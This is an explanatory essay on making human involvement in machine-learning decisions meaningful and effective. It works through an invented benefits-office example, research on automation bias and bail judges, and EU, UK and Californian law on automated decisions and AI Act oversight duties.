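# Human involvement in machine-learning decisions: making it meaningful and keeping it so

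## What human involvement in a machine-learning decision means

Public offices, banks, employers and hospitals use machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from past cases, to score people, rank them or recommend what should happen to them. Often a person still makes or signs the final decision. This role is usually called "human oversight" or "human in the loop", and lawmakers rely on it to catch the system's mistakes and to keep somebody answerable for the result. A mediated decision is one that a person makes or signs after a system has scored, ranked or recommended. The reviewer is the person who sees the system's output and can accept or change it, whether their job title is judge, radiologist or clerk.

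In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model that reads new applications each month and proposes 1,000 refusals. Of these, 900 are correct and 100 are for applicants who qualify, but nobody in the office knows in advance which 100 are wrong. A caseworker must confirm each refusal before the letter is sent. If the caseworker disagrees and grants the benefit, that is an override, a departure from what the system proposed. The software company that sold the model to the office is the provider, and the office is the deployer because it uses the system on people.

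### Where a person can stand

The office could truthfully tell applicants that humans are involved under any of four arrangements. Caseworkers could decide each application themselves, using the model's score as one piece of advice. They could approve every proposed refusal, as they do now. The office could send refusals automatically while a caseworker monitors them and stops any letter that looks wrong. Or caseworkers could get involved only when an applicant appeals.

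*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by what the person's contribution causes. Involvement is constitutive when the process can't produce a decision without the person. It is corrective when the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the person to a gate in the first case and a switch in the second. An easy test of which kind an office has is what would happen if every caseworker were off sick for a day. If refusals need a caseworker's approval, they would pile up and no applicant would hear anything. If refusal letters go out at five o'clock unless somebody stops them, all of that day's refusals would go out, including the wrong ones.

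Deciding with advice and approving each output are both constitutive, then, while watching the stream of outputs is corrective. The levels of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 place approval at level 5 and a limited time for a veto at level 6, as if the two differed only in degree. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind between those levels.

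Corrective involvement also varies in timing. A caseworker who can stop a refusal letter before it takes effect can protect that applicant. An auditor who reads last month's logs and has the model retrained helps future applicants but leaves last month's refusals in place. A manager who rules in advance that the model may never propose refusing an applicant with a terminal illness shapes decisions without looking at any of them. Baum and Laux call these three modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. Appeals fit this scheme awkwardly. An appeals officer's role is corrective because the refusal goes out without her involvement. She can reverse an individual decision, but only after it has taken effect and only for applicants who complain.

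None of this shows how well the person does the job. A compulsory sign-off stays constitutive however routine it becomes, but Baum and Laux say explicitly that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone the organisation has prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene so that the risks fall substantially. In their account, oversight is always corrective. The caseworker in the benefits office therefore has two roles, because she runs the process by confirming refusals and is also supposed to check it from outside. Baum and Laux expect the first role to erode the critical distance that the second needs, though they accept that the person who must sign off is sometimes the only plausible overseer.

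### Whose decision it is, and whether it is a better one

People constantly confuse two questions about the caseworker: whether the refusal is really her decision, and whether her part in it makes refusals more accurate or less harmful.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, comes close to separating meaningful from effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful when the person takes an active part and makes the system's decisions better, instead of performing a formality or a symbolic gesture. The person involved must have the power and position to monitor in substance. Effective oversight has a tangible positive impact on outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better and more reliable. The two definitions overlap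 because both include improving decisions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

Meaningful involvement and effective oversight are worth distinguishing because they require different evidence. Involvement is meaningful when the person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Looking at how the office works can establish this. Oversight is effective when it measurably improves outcomes, and establishing that requires knowing which decisions were right. The legal question is mostly whether involvement is meaningful, since a decision without it legally counts as solely automated.

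In 2017 Durham Constabulary, in the north of England, introduced HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and presents the case as one where decision support risked becoming automated decision-making in practice. The concern is reasonable, but frequent agreement alone doesn't show that officers were deferring to the tool, because careful officers would also frequently agree with a tool that was usually right.

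American bail decisions offer a clear example of human involvement that passes the first test but fails the second. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. Judges pay attention to the recommendation, since release rates fall sharply at the score where it changes from release to detention. But they also often override it, for defendants at both ends of the risk scale, so their decisions are not automated.

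Measuring whether the overrides help is harder, because judges differ in leniency and nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes, then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Matching the release rates removes the effect of leniency, so any gap reflects skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones. On average the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% above the mean. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, but their abstract on the site of the *Review of Economic Studies*, a peer-reviewed journal, gives the same 90% and 10%.

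These findings do not justify removing people from the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial of another pretrial tool. The tool's recommendations did not make a judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made them less accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on courts, concluded that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Bail is also an unusual task, because a judge has to predict what a stranger will do, whereas a caseworker can often check the file to see whether the applicant's income was under the limit. The lesson from the bail studies that applies more widely is that a reviewer can have real authority, use it every day and make decisions worse.

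Human involvement can also improve outcomes without anyone considering an applicant's case. Suppose a clerk in the benefits office never reads a file but sends back every refusal with a blank income field, because the model handles blanks badly. This prevents some wrong refusals.

Another question is how much the algorithm's output influences the expert's decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, measures this by testing only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. It does not test whether the expert or the algorithm was right.

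### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for a person to do it effectively. They claim that a person is effective if and only if all four hold.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker lacks it if her "disagree" button only adds a note to a field that nobody reads, and the letter goes out anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. The external advisory group of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, was in a similar position in 2020. Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

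Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. If the caseworker can reverse the refusal but can't see the payslips, she has no way to discover that the model counted a one-off back payment as monthly salary. She sees only "income above limit", which gives her no reason to reverse the refusal.

Self-control, in their sense, is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. It fails when a reviewer is exhausted or ill, or when the work is so monotonous that an ordinary person's mind drifts. Late on a Friday, a caseworker may have the payslip open and still miss the line that matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking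 of 82 student answers. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The four small workshops explored what people need from an interface, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is, but the task closely resembles the caseworker's.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone else's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More ordinary motives can also break the condition. If the office requires a written justification for every override but none for a confirmation, a caseworker who has spotted an error may still confirm the refusal to avoid writing the justification.

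On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The caseworker whose button does nothing is therefore not to blame for the wrong refusals, even though she signs them. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that helps a person meet the conditions and keep meeting them.

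The list of conditions is useful for finding out why a review fails, because each missing condition calls for a different repair. A better explanation on the screen, for example, will not help someone whose button does nothing. The list is weaker as proof that a review succeeds. The bail judges had power over the outcome and, as far as anyone can tell, self-control and decent intentions. They also had information that the algorithm lacked. Yet most of them gave too much weight to weak signals, such as an out-of-state address. One can say that their epistemic access was therefore insufficient, but this was clear only from the misconduct figures. The definitions deliberately leave "sufficient" open, so in practice somebody has to use results to decide what counts as sufficient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines the effectiveness of oversight by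 whether harms become less likely and less severe.

### Catching errors and missing them

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches through cues for evidence that something is wrong. Two numbers measure performance at this task. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, here out of the benefits office's 100 wrong refusals. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, here out of the other 900. Both are needed because a caseworker who overturns everything has a perfect hit rate, and one who confirms everything never raises a false alarm. Since the office doesn't know which refusals are wrong, it also needs a way to test reviewers. One way is to place seeded cases, which are test cases with a known error, among the real ones and see whether reviewers catch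 them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output too readily, or to miss what the system fails to flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker commits an error of commission when she confirms a refusal even though a document in the file contradicts it. An error of omission occurs when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for instance when the file shows that the applicant also qualifies for a housing supplement but the screen shows only the refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are.

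A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better model will produce fewer wrong refusals, but if this finding holds for caseworkers, the office should expect its staff to catch a smaller share of them.

The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence for relying on the algorithm. Other researchers use the term only for people who turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) calls the wider attitude "automation distrust bias" and attributes it to scepticism about the technology or exaggerated faith in common sense and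 human expertise. In the benefits office, such distrust shows up as a high false-alarm rate and automation bias as a low hit rate.

Selective adherence combines the two in one reviewer, who follows the system's advice when it fits her prior beliefs or stereotypes and rejects it when it does not. A caseworker might confirm refusals without checking them when the applicant belongs to a minority she thinks of as lazy, but search the file for grounds to overturn a refusal when the applicant reminds her of her neighbours. Her overall accuracy could look acceptable, and the office would have to calculate it separately for each group of applicants to notice the bias.

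### What makes an arrangement durable

All of this describes a review at one time and place. An arrangement is durable if its review still works later or after a move to another setting.

Human oversight can weaken over time as both the reviewers and the model change. When a system performs well for a while, reviewers reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, and a habit can develop for which Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness". Deskilling happens more slowly, as people who work with automated help for years lose the ability to do the task without it. Baum and Laux describe a subtler change in a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Long exposure to the alerts has changed her idea of what a patient in danger looks like, so even when she overrules the system, she judges partly by its criteria and is a less independent check. The model's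 performance can also decline over time, which Gaube and colleagues call drift and list among the risks that overseers have to watch for. Signs of drift may be visible only across many cases, and not to a reviewer looking at a single file.

A change of setting can make a good arrangement ineffective. The EDPS lists among the common false assumptions that a system will keep operating under the conditions its designers had in mind. Human review also depends on conditions, and Sterz and colleagues accept that the same oversight may be effective in one context and not in another. Suppose a neighbouring town adopts the benefits office's model and also requires a caseworker to confirm every refusal. Many more of its applicants are self-employed, with incomes that vary widely from month to month, and its caseworkers have no access to tax records. The model will probably make more mistakes there,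 and the caseworkers will have less information to check its refusals against.

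## Deciding whether the law treats the decision as human

Before the benefits office can judge how well its caseworkers review refusals, it needs to know which legal rules those refusals fall under. In the EU, and in Britain under an amended version of the same law, this turns on whether the refusals lack meaningful human involvement and so count as solely automated decisions. No statute lays out a procedure for settling the matter. Taken together, though, the legislation, the court rulings and the regulators' guidance amount to four questions:

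1. Is there a decision about a person, and which step in the process is it?
2. Does it have a legal effect on that person, or an effect of similar weight?
3. Did somebody with the authority and competence to decide weigh the case?
4. Could that person's judgment have changed the outcome before it took effect?

The rules on automated decisions don't apply if no step counts as a decision, or if the decision has only a slight effect on the person. A significant decision falls outside those rules only if a suitable person weighed the case and could still have changed the result. The British regulator's draft guidance has a shorter list, which the law firm Wiggin summarises as whether there is a decision, whether it is significant and whether it is solely automated. Splitting the last point in two helps because some organisations use a reviewer who can't judge the case, while others involve the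 reviewer too late to change the result.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A public benefits office would more likely rely on a national law, which must contain its own safeguards.

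Human involvement therefore matters at two points. Before a decision is made, it can keep the decision outside Article 22. Afterwards, it is a remedy for someone who has already received an automated decision. An office that refuses applicants automatically and employs excellent appeals officers offers the remedy, but its refusals are still solely automated.

An organisation cannot get round the prohibition by having somebody sign whatever the system produces, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in February 2018. The guidelines call this "fabricating human involvement" and give the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must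 consider all the relevant data.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave "meaningful" largely undefined. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tries to clarify the term, drawing on the guidelines, the research literature, some court decisions and the experience of AP staff. The AP stresses that the draft is not a checklist, because the circumstances of each case are decisive.

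### Finding the decision

In the benefits office, the decision could be the model's score, the proposal to refuse, the caseworker's confirmation or the letter. Which step counts as the decision affects whether the law treats it as human, because a person may have weighed one step and never seen another.

The leading ruling came from the EU Court of Justice in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and supplies it to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or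 end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that if producing the score did not count as a decision, people would be less protected, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

The ruling does not specify how much a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. As with the Durham officers, the rate of agreement can't settle this by itself. In the benefits office, where 100 of the 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, a caseworker who reviewed perfectly would still confirm 900. If the records show 990 confirmations, she corrected at most 10 of the wrong refusals, which looks much more like a token role, but the office can draw that conclusion only if it already knows how often the model is wrong. SCHUFA's case also involved two organisations. When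 a single office both runs the model and makes the final decision, the gap that concerned the judges is smaller, and a court might simply ask whether the caseworker's confirmation was genuine.

Many real processes have several stages, some automated and some not. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, set out five complications that this creates for Article 22:

- An organisation may have adequate human input in general and still automate the decision for some people. Suppose the office sent refusals without review whenever the model was more than 99% confident. Those applicants would have had no human decision, however carefully caseworkers treated everyone else.
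- It may be unclear which step is the decision, as in SCHUFA's case.
- An automated step can have a significant effect on some people and hardly any on others. If a model grants the easy applications at once and sends the remainder to a caseworker, it is uncertain whether one should judge the step by what it could do to an applicant or by what it did to this one.
- An early automated step can rule out results that a person would otherwise have been able to choose. An employer's software might rank 500 applicants and show a manager the top 20. However much thought the manager gives to those 20, nobody has considered the other 480.
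- Attention to the final step can distract from earlier ones that matter more.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes. Two years later, the SCHUFA ruling confirmed that the decision can be made before the case reaches the person who signs, but it did not settle how the law treats the 480 people left off the manager's list. On the Court's broad reading of "decision", leaving them off looks like a decision the software made alone. The British regulator has found employers describing recruitment tools of this sort as mere decision support.

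That regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also takes a broad view of what a decision is. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance covers outcomes that an organisation reaches after analysis or consideration and that may affect what happens to a person. It excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. This boundary is hard to apply to benefits, because an income limit is a rule set by a human, but a model that reads payslips and estimates whether the applicant is over the limit does more than apply that rule.

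### Whether the effect is significant

The 2018 guidelines list refusing a social benefit to which the law entitles people as an example of a legal effect, so the benefits office can easily tell that its refusals count. For effects that are not legal, the regulators consider whether the decision substantially changes a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions with such effects are usually about credit, employment, education or health care.

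The same decision can also affect some people more than others. Inside Privacy reports the ICO's example of an automated freeze on a bank account, which may be an inconvenience for one customer and a serious matter for another. In such cases, the ICO encourages organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can accurately identify the people the decision will significantly affect.

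### Whether somebody weighed the case

A reviewer has to be able to consider information that the system did not use. In one of the AP's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, an algorithm produces a wrong result from an address field that is empty because the person lives at a protected location. The AP warns that if reviewers have no discretion to judge whether such information matters, the decision could still count as solely automated. It also wants that discretion to be limited, because asking people for more information intrudes on them and reviewers have biases of their own.

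The AP takes competence to mean the knowledge and skill to make the decision, plus a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. One person may not have both, particularly in medicine, and the AP accepts that a team can have them collectively. The ICO's draft contains a similar requirement, which Inside Privacy summarises as training and qualifications that let the reviewer understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

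Formal authority isn't enough either. The AP describes a manager who receives an automated email about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. The manager may be formally free to disagree, but Sterz and colleagues would say that the manager lacks causal power, and the legal test leads to the same result through different reasoning. The AP also holds that involvement becomes less meaningful as the time for it shrinks, though it sets no minimum number of minutes because the right amount depends on the decision. It cites Wagner's research on social media moderators, who typically had a few seconds for each post. He concluded that their presence partly served to suggest human agency where there was very little.

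Instructions given to the reviewer can also undermine the test. The AP gives the example of an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if the assessors were competent and had plenty of time, the intermediary would have settled much of the result in advance.

### Whether the review came in time

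According to an article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings, the ICO's draft requires active review before a decision takes effect. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO also does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because that work happens before there is a real decision to influence.

This sorts the four arrangements that the benefits office was considering. If caseworkers decide each application with the score as advice, the decisions are theirs, provided they do weigh the cases. If they must approve each proposed refusal, they are involved early enough, and whether the decision counts as human depends on the quality of their review. The AP regards a bare check on finished output as a weak form of involvement, because in effect the algorithm has already decided, though it accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can be meaningful.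 If letters go out automatically while a caseworker watches for odd ones, she considers only the letters she opens, and it is hard to see how the rest could count as human decisions. If caseworkers are involved only on appeal, the refusals have already taken effect, so they are solely automated too.

A manager's rule that the model may never propose refusing a terminally ill applicant would not change whether the law treats the model's other refusals as human decisions. The rule may protect more people than a tired caseworker does, but it does not count towards meeting the legal test.

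### The Uber dismissals

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Deactivation was clearly a decision, because it ended a driver's access to work through the app, and the lost income clearly made it significant.

The dispute was about whether a person had weighed the cases. Uber said that software flagged suspicious activity and a specialist risk team then investigated, with two employees having to agree before a permanent deactivation. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human involvement in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The judges found that, on the evidence, the human part was not much more than a purely symbolic act. The timing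 of the review was not the problem, because by Uber's account the team acted before the deactivation became permanent.

The ruling establishes that Uber, which was in the best position to describe its employees' work, failed to show that they did not approve everything the software flagged. It does not establish that they did, but the practical consequence is the same for any organisation in Uber's place. A rule that two people must agree describes the procedure, and the court wanted to know what those two people knew and did. The 2018 guidelines already advised organisations to record, in their data protection impact assessment, how much human involvement there is and at what stage. If the benefits office had been the defendant, a log of confirmations would have helped it little without evidence of what the caseworkers read and how they were able to disagree.

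On the same day, the court ruled in two related cases about what drivers are entitled to know. One concerned Uber's systems for allocating and pricing rides, and the other concerned Ola, a rival company that built earnings profiles of its drivers and scored the probability that each was committing fraud. The court ordered both companies to explain this kind of automated decision-making. Nobody at either company decides that a particular driver should be offered less work, but the scores and profiles contribute to that result. The court was thus already considering the steps before the final decision eight months before the SCHUFA ruling.

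### Britain since February 2026

Most of the drivers in the dismissal case worked in Britain, where the law has since changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A puts the test into the statute for the first time. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about health. For those that remain allowed, Article 22C requires safeguards: the organisation must give people information about the decision and enable them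 to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, without a new Act, that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

Making a decision without a human therefore has much milder legal consequences than before. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". If a British company now dismissed drivers as Uber did, the lack of meaningful human involvement would not by itself make the dismissals unlawful, as long as the company had a valid legal basis and used no special category data. The drivers' complaint would instead be about missing safeguards. The benefits office has less freedom with disability claims because they involve health data. To automate those decisions, it would need either the applicant's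 explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal rule that makes the automated decision necessary or authorises it.

The classification still matters because the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. An organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will not have provided those safeguards. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

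So far the details exist only in draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) opened for consultation on 31 March, and Mondaq's article expected a final version in the summer. That version seems not to have appeared by 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, because regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare one. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected it in 2026, and Mondaq's article expected it in 2027. The later date now looks more likely, since Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still called the code forthcoming on 9 November and said a consultation on AI agents would help to shape it.

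### California's definition

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must meet all three requirements: know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the duties for significant decisions from 1 January 2027.

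This definition resembles the one in the European guidelines, but usefully makes analysing the case an explicit requirement. An employee who has full power to disagree but never looks at the file does not meet it. But the Californian rules cover less of the process leading up to a human decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the regulator dropped this from the final text. A lender's employee who analyses an application and then gives great weight to a credit score would probably fall outside the Californian rules, while under the SCHUFA ruling the score might itself be a decision. The Californian rules also bind only businesses, not public bodies, so they would apply to a company that deactivated drivers' accounts but not to a Californian benefits office.

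### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In the EU, Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The second change matters more in practice because, under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation claiming necessity has to show that no less intrusive method would work, so the availability of a human decision counts against it. Without that obstacle, a platform that wanted to dismiss drivers automatically could use the contract exception much more easily.

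The governments of the member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less enthusiastic. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a leaked compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. In a later draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), recital 38 again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it. Under the recital, where several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one. Recitals explain a law and cannot override its articles, but courts use them to interpret ambiguous words such as "necessary".

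The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describe its main GDPR amendments, including a decision to keep the existing definition of personal data, but neither mentions Article 22. The omission suggests that no dramatic rewrite of Article 22 remains in the mandate, but a change to a single sentence on contracts could easily have gone unmentioned. When White reported, the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before negotiations between the institutions can start. In the meantime, Article 22 applies as it stands.

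### What the AI Act requires instead

The EU's AI Act instead bases its human oversight duties on what an organisation uses a system for, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and recruiting or managing workers. The benefits office's use of its model is on the list even if caseworkers decide every case carefully.

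Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, here the software company. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
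- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt its operation.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, so the office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted the postponement on 29 June 2026.

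Article 14 may well protect people better than Article 22 does. Article 22 stops applying once a competent caseworker really weighs each refusal. The applicant then loses its specific protections, even if the caseworker's decisions are worse than the model's, as most of the bail judges' were. This also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer just so that the decision counts as human. Adding a reviewer does not avoid Article 14, which covers mediated decisions as well as automated ones. Article 14 also aims to reduce harm, and it mentions a known weakness of human reviewers that Article 22 does not.

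The argument has limits. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require them to overcome it, and neither article obliges the office to find out how many of its 100 wrong refusals the caseworkers catch. Article 14 also does not guarantee that anyone will look at a particular applicant's file. An office could reasonably claim to comply if it sent every refusal automatically and employed trained staff to monitor the system and stop it when it malfunctioned. A separate article of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but no article of the Act entitles an applicant to have a person reconsider her case. For that she would still need Article 22 or the ordinary appeal rights in national benefits law.

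## Deciding what the reviewer is there to do

The benefits office could comply with all of these laws without deciding what it wants its caseworkers to contribute. "Check the refusals" could mean catching the model's errors, adding facts the model lacks, treating the applicant as an individual, or answering for the decision. The office needs to choose, because a caseworker who does one of these well may be no use for another.

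### Four purposes and the people they need

A caseworker can catch errors without speaking to the applicant, but she has to be able to work out the right answer from the file, and it helps if she knows where the model usually goes wrong. If she is there to add facts, she probably has to speak to the applicant, or at least look at records that the model can't read. However careful she is, she can't add anything if she has only the information the model was given.

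To treat an applicant as an individual, a caseworker needs discretion under the rules to depart from the usual result and the judgment to know when to use it. Whoever answers for the decision must be senior enough to explain a refusal to the applicant or a court, and to change the office's practice if the explanation turns out to be a bad one. In many offices, that person would be a manager who never reads the applicant's file.

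Gaube and colleagues also match people to tasks. Domain experts might judge individual outputs while developers monitor the system's technical performance. They describe three ways oversight can be effective, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone so reliably that the person and system together do better than either would alone. When a caseworker takes over applications the model can't read, that is a handover. Asking caseworkers to confirm every refusal relies on error detection, and an office that expects these checks to produce better decisions than the model alone is relying on synergy.

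The purpose also determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose an applicant's income was £10 over the limit for one month because her employer paid her late, and the rules let caseworkers disregard a small excess in exceptional circumstances. A caseworker who grants the benefit has done her job if she is there to treat applicants as individuals. But an office that counts every departure from the income limit as an error will record the same grant as a false alarm.

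### When review reduces errors

If the purpose is to catch errors, the office can calculate whether review is worth having. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, H the reviewers' hit rate and F their false-alarm rate. Out of N outputs, eN are wrong, and the reviewers correct eHN of them. The other (1 − e)N are right, and the reviewers wrongly change (1 − e)FN of those. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

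eH > (1 − e)F

In the benefits office, e is 10%. If H is 60% and F is 5%, the caseworkers correct 60 of the 100 wrong refusals but also overturn 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 40 wrong refusals and 45 wrong grants, so the office makes 85 errors instead of 100. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% offsets most of the corrections, because it applies to nine times as many cases as the hit rate does.

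Suppose the software company improves the model so that only 30 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong. The same caseworkers correct 18 of them and wrongly overturn about 48 of the other 970. The office now makes about 60 errors, twice as many as the model would have made alone, even though the caseworkers are as careful as before. Rearranging the condition gives e > F / (F + H). With these caseworkers, review reduces errors only if the model gets more than about 7.7% of its refusals wrong.

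In practice, H and F would probably change with the model. The review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people catch a smaller share of errors when automation is constantly accurate, and the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot. But caseworkers who learn that the model is usually right may overrule it less, which would lower F. The office has to measure both rates again after each major change, for instance with seeded cases.

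The calculation also weights the two kinds of error equally, which few people would accept. A wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrong grant costs public money that the office may be able to recover. If leaving a wrong refusal in place is w times as bad as reversing a correct one, review does more good than harm when weH > (1 − e)F. For the improved model, 18w must exceed 48.5, so w must be at least 2.7. For the original model, w only has to exceed 0.75.

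A ratio of 2.7 is easy to defend for a benefit that people live on. But the office should settle on a ratio before it sees the results, because a high enough one can justify almost any review. If w is 5, these caseworkers are worth having as long as the model gets more than about 1.6% of its refusals wrong. This calculation leaves out the caseworkers' time and the mistakes among the applications the model proposes to grant, which nobody in this example checks.

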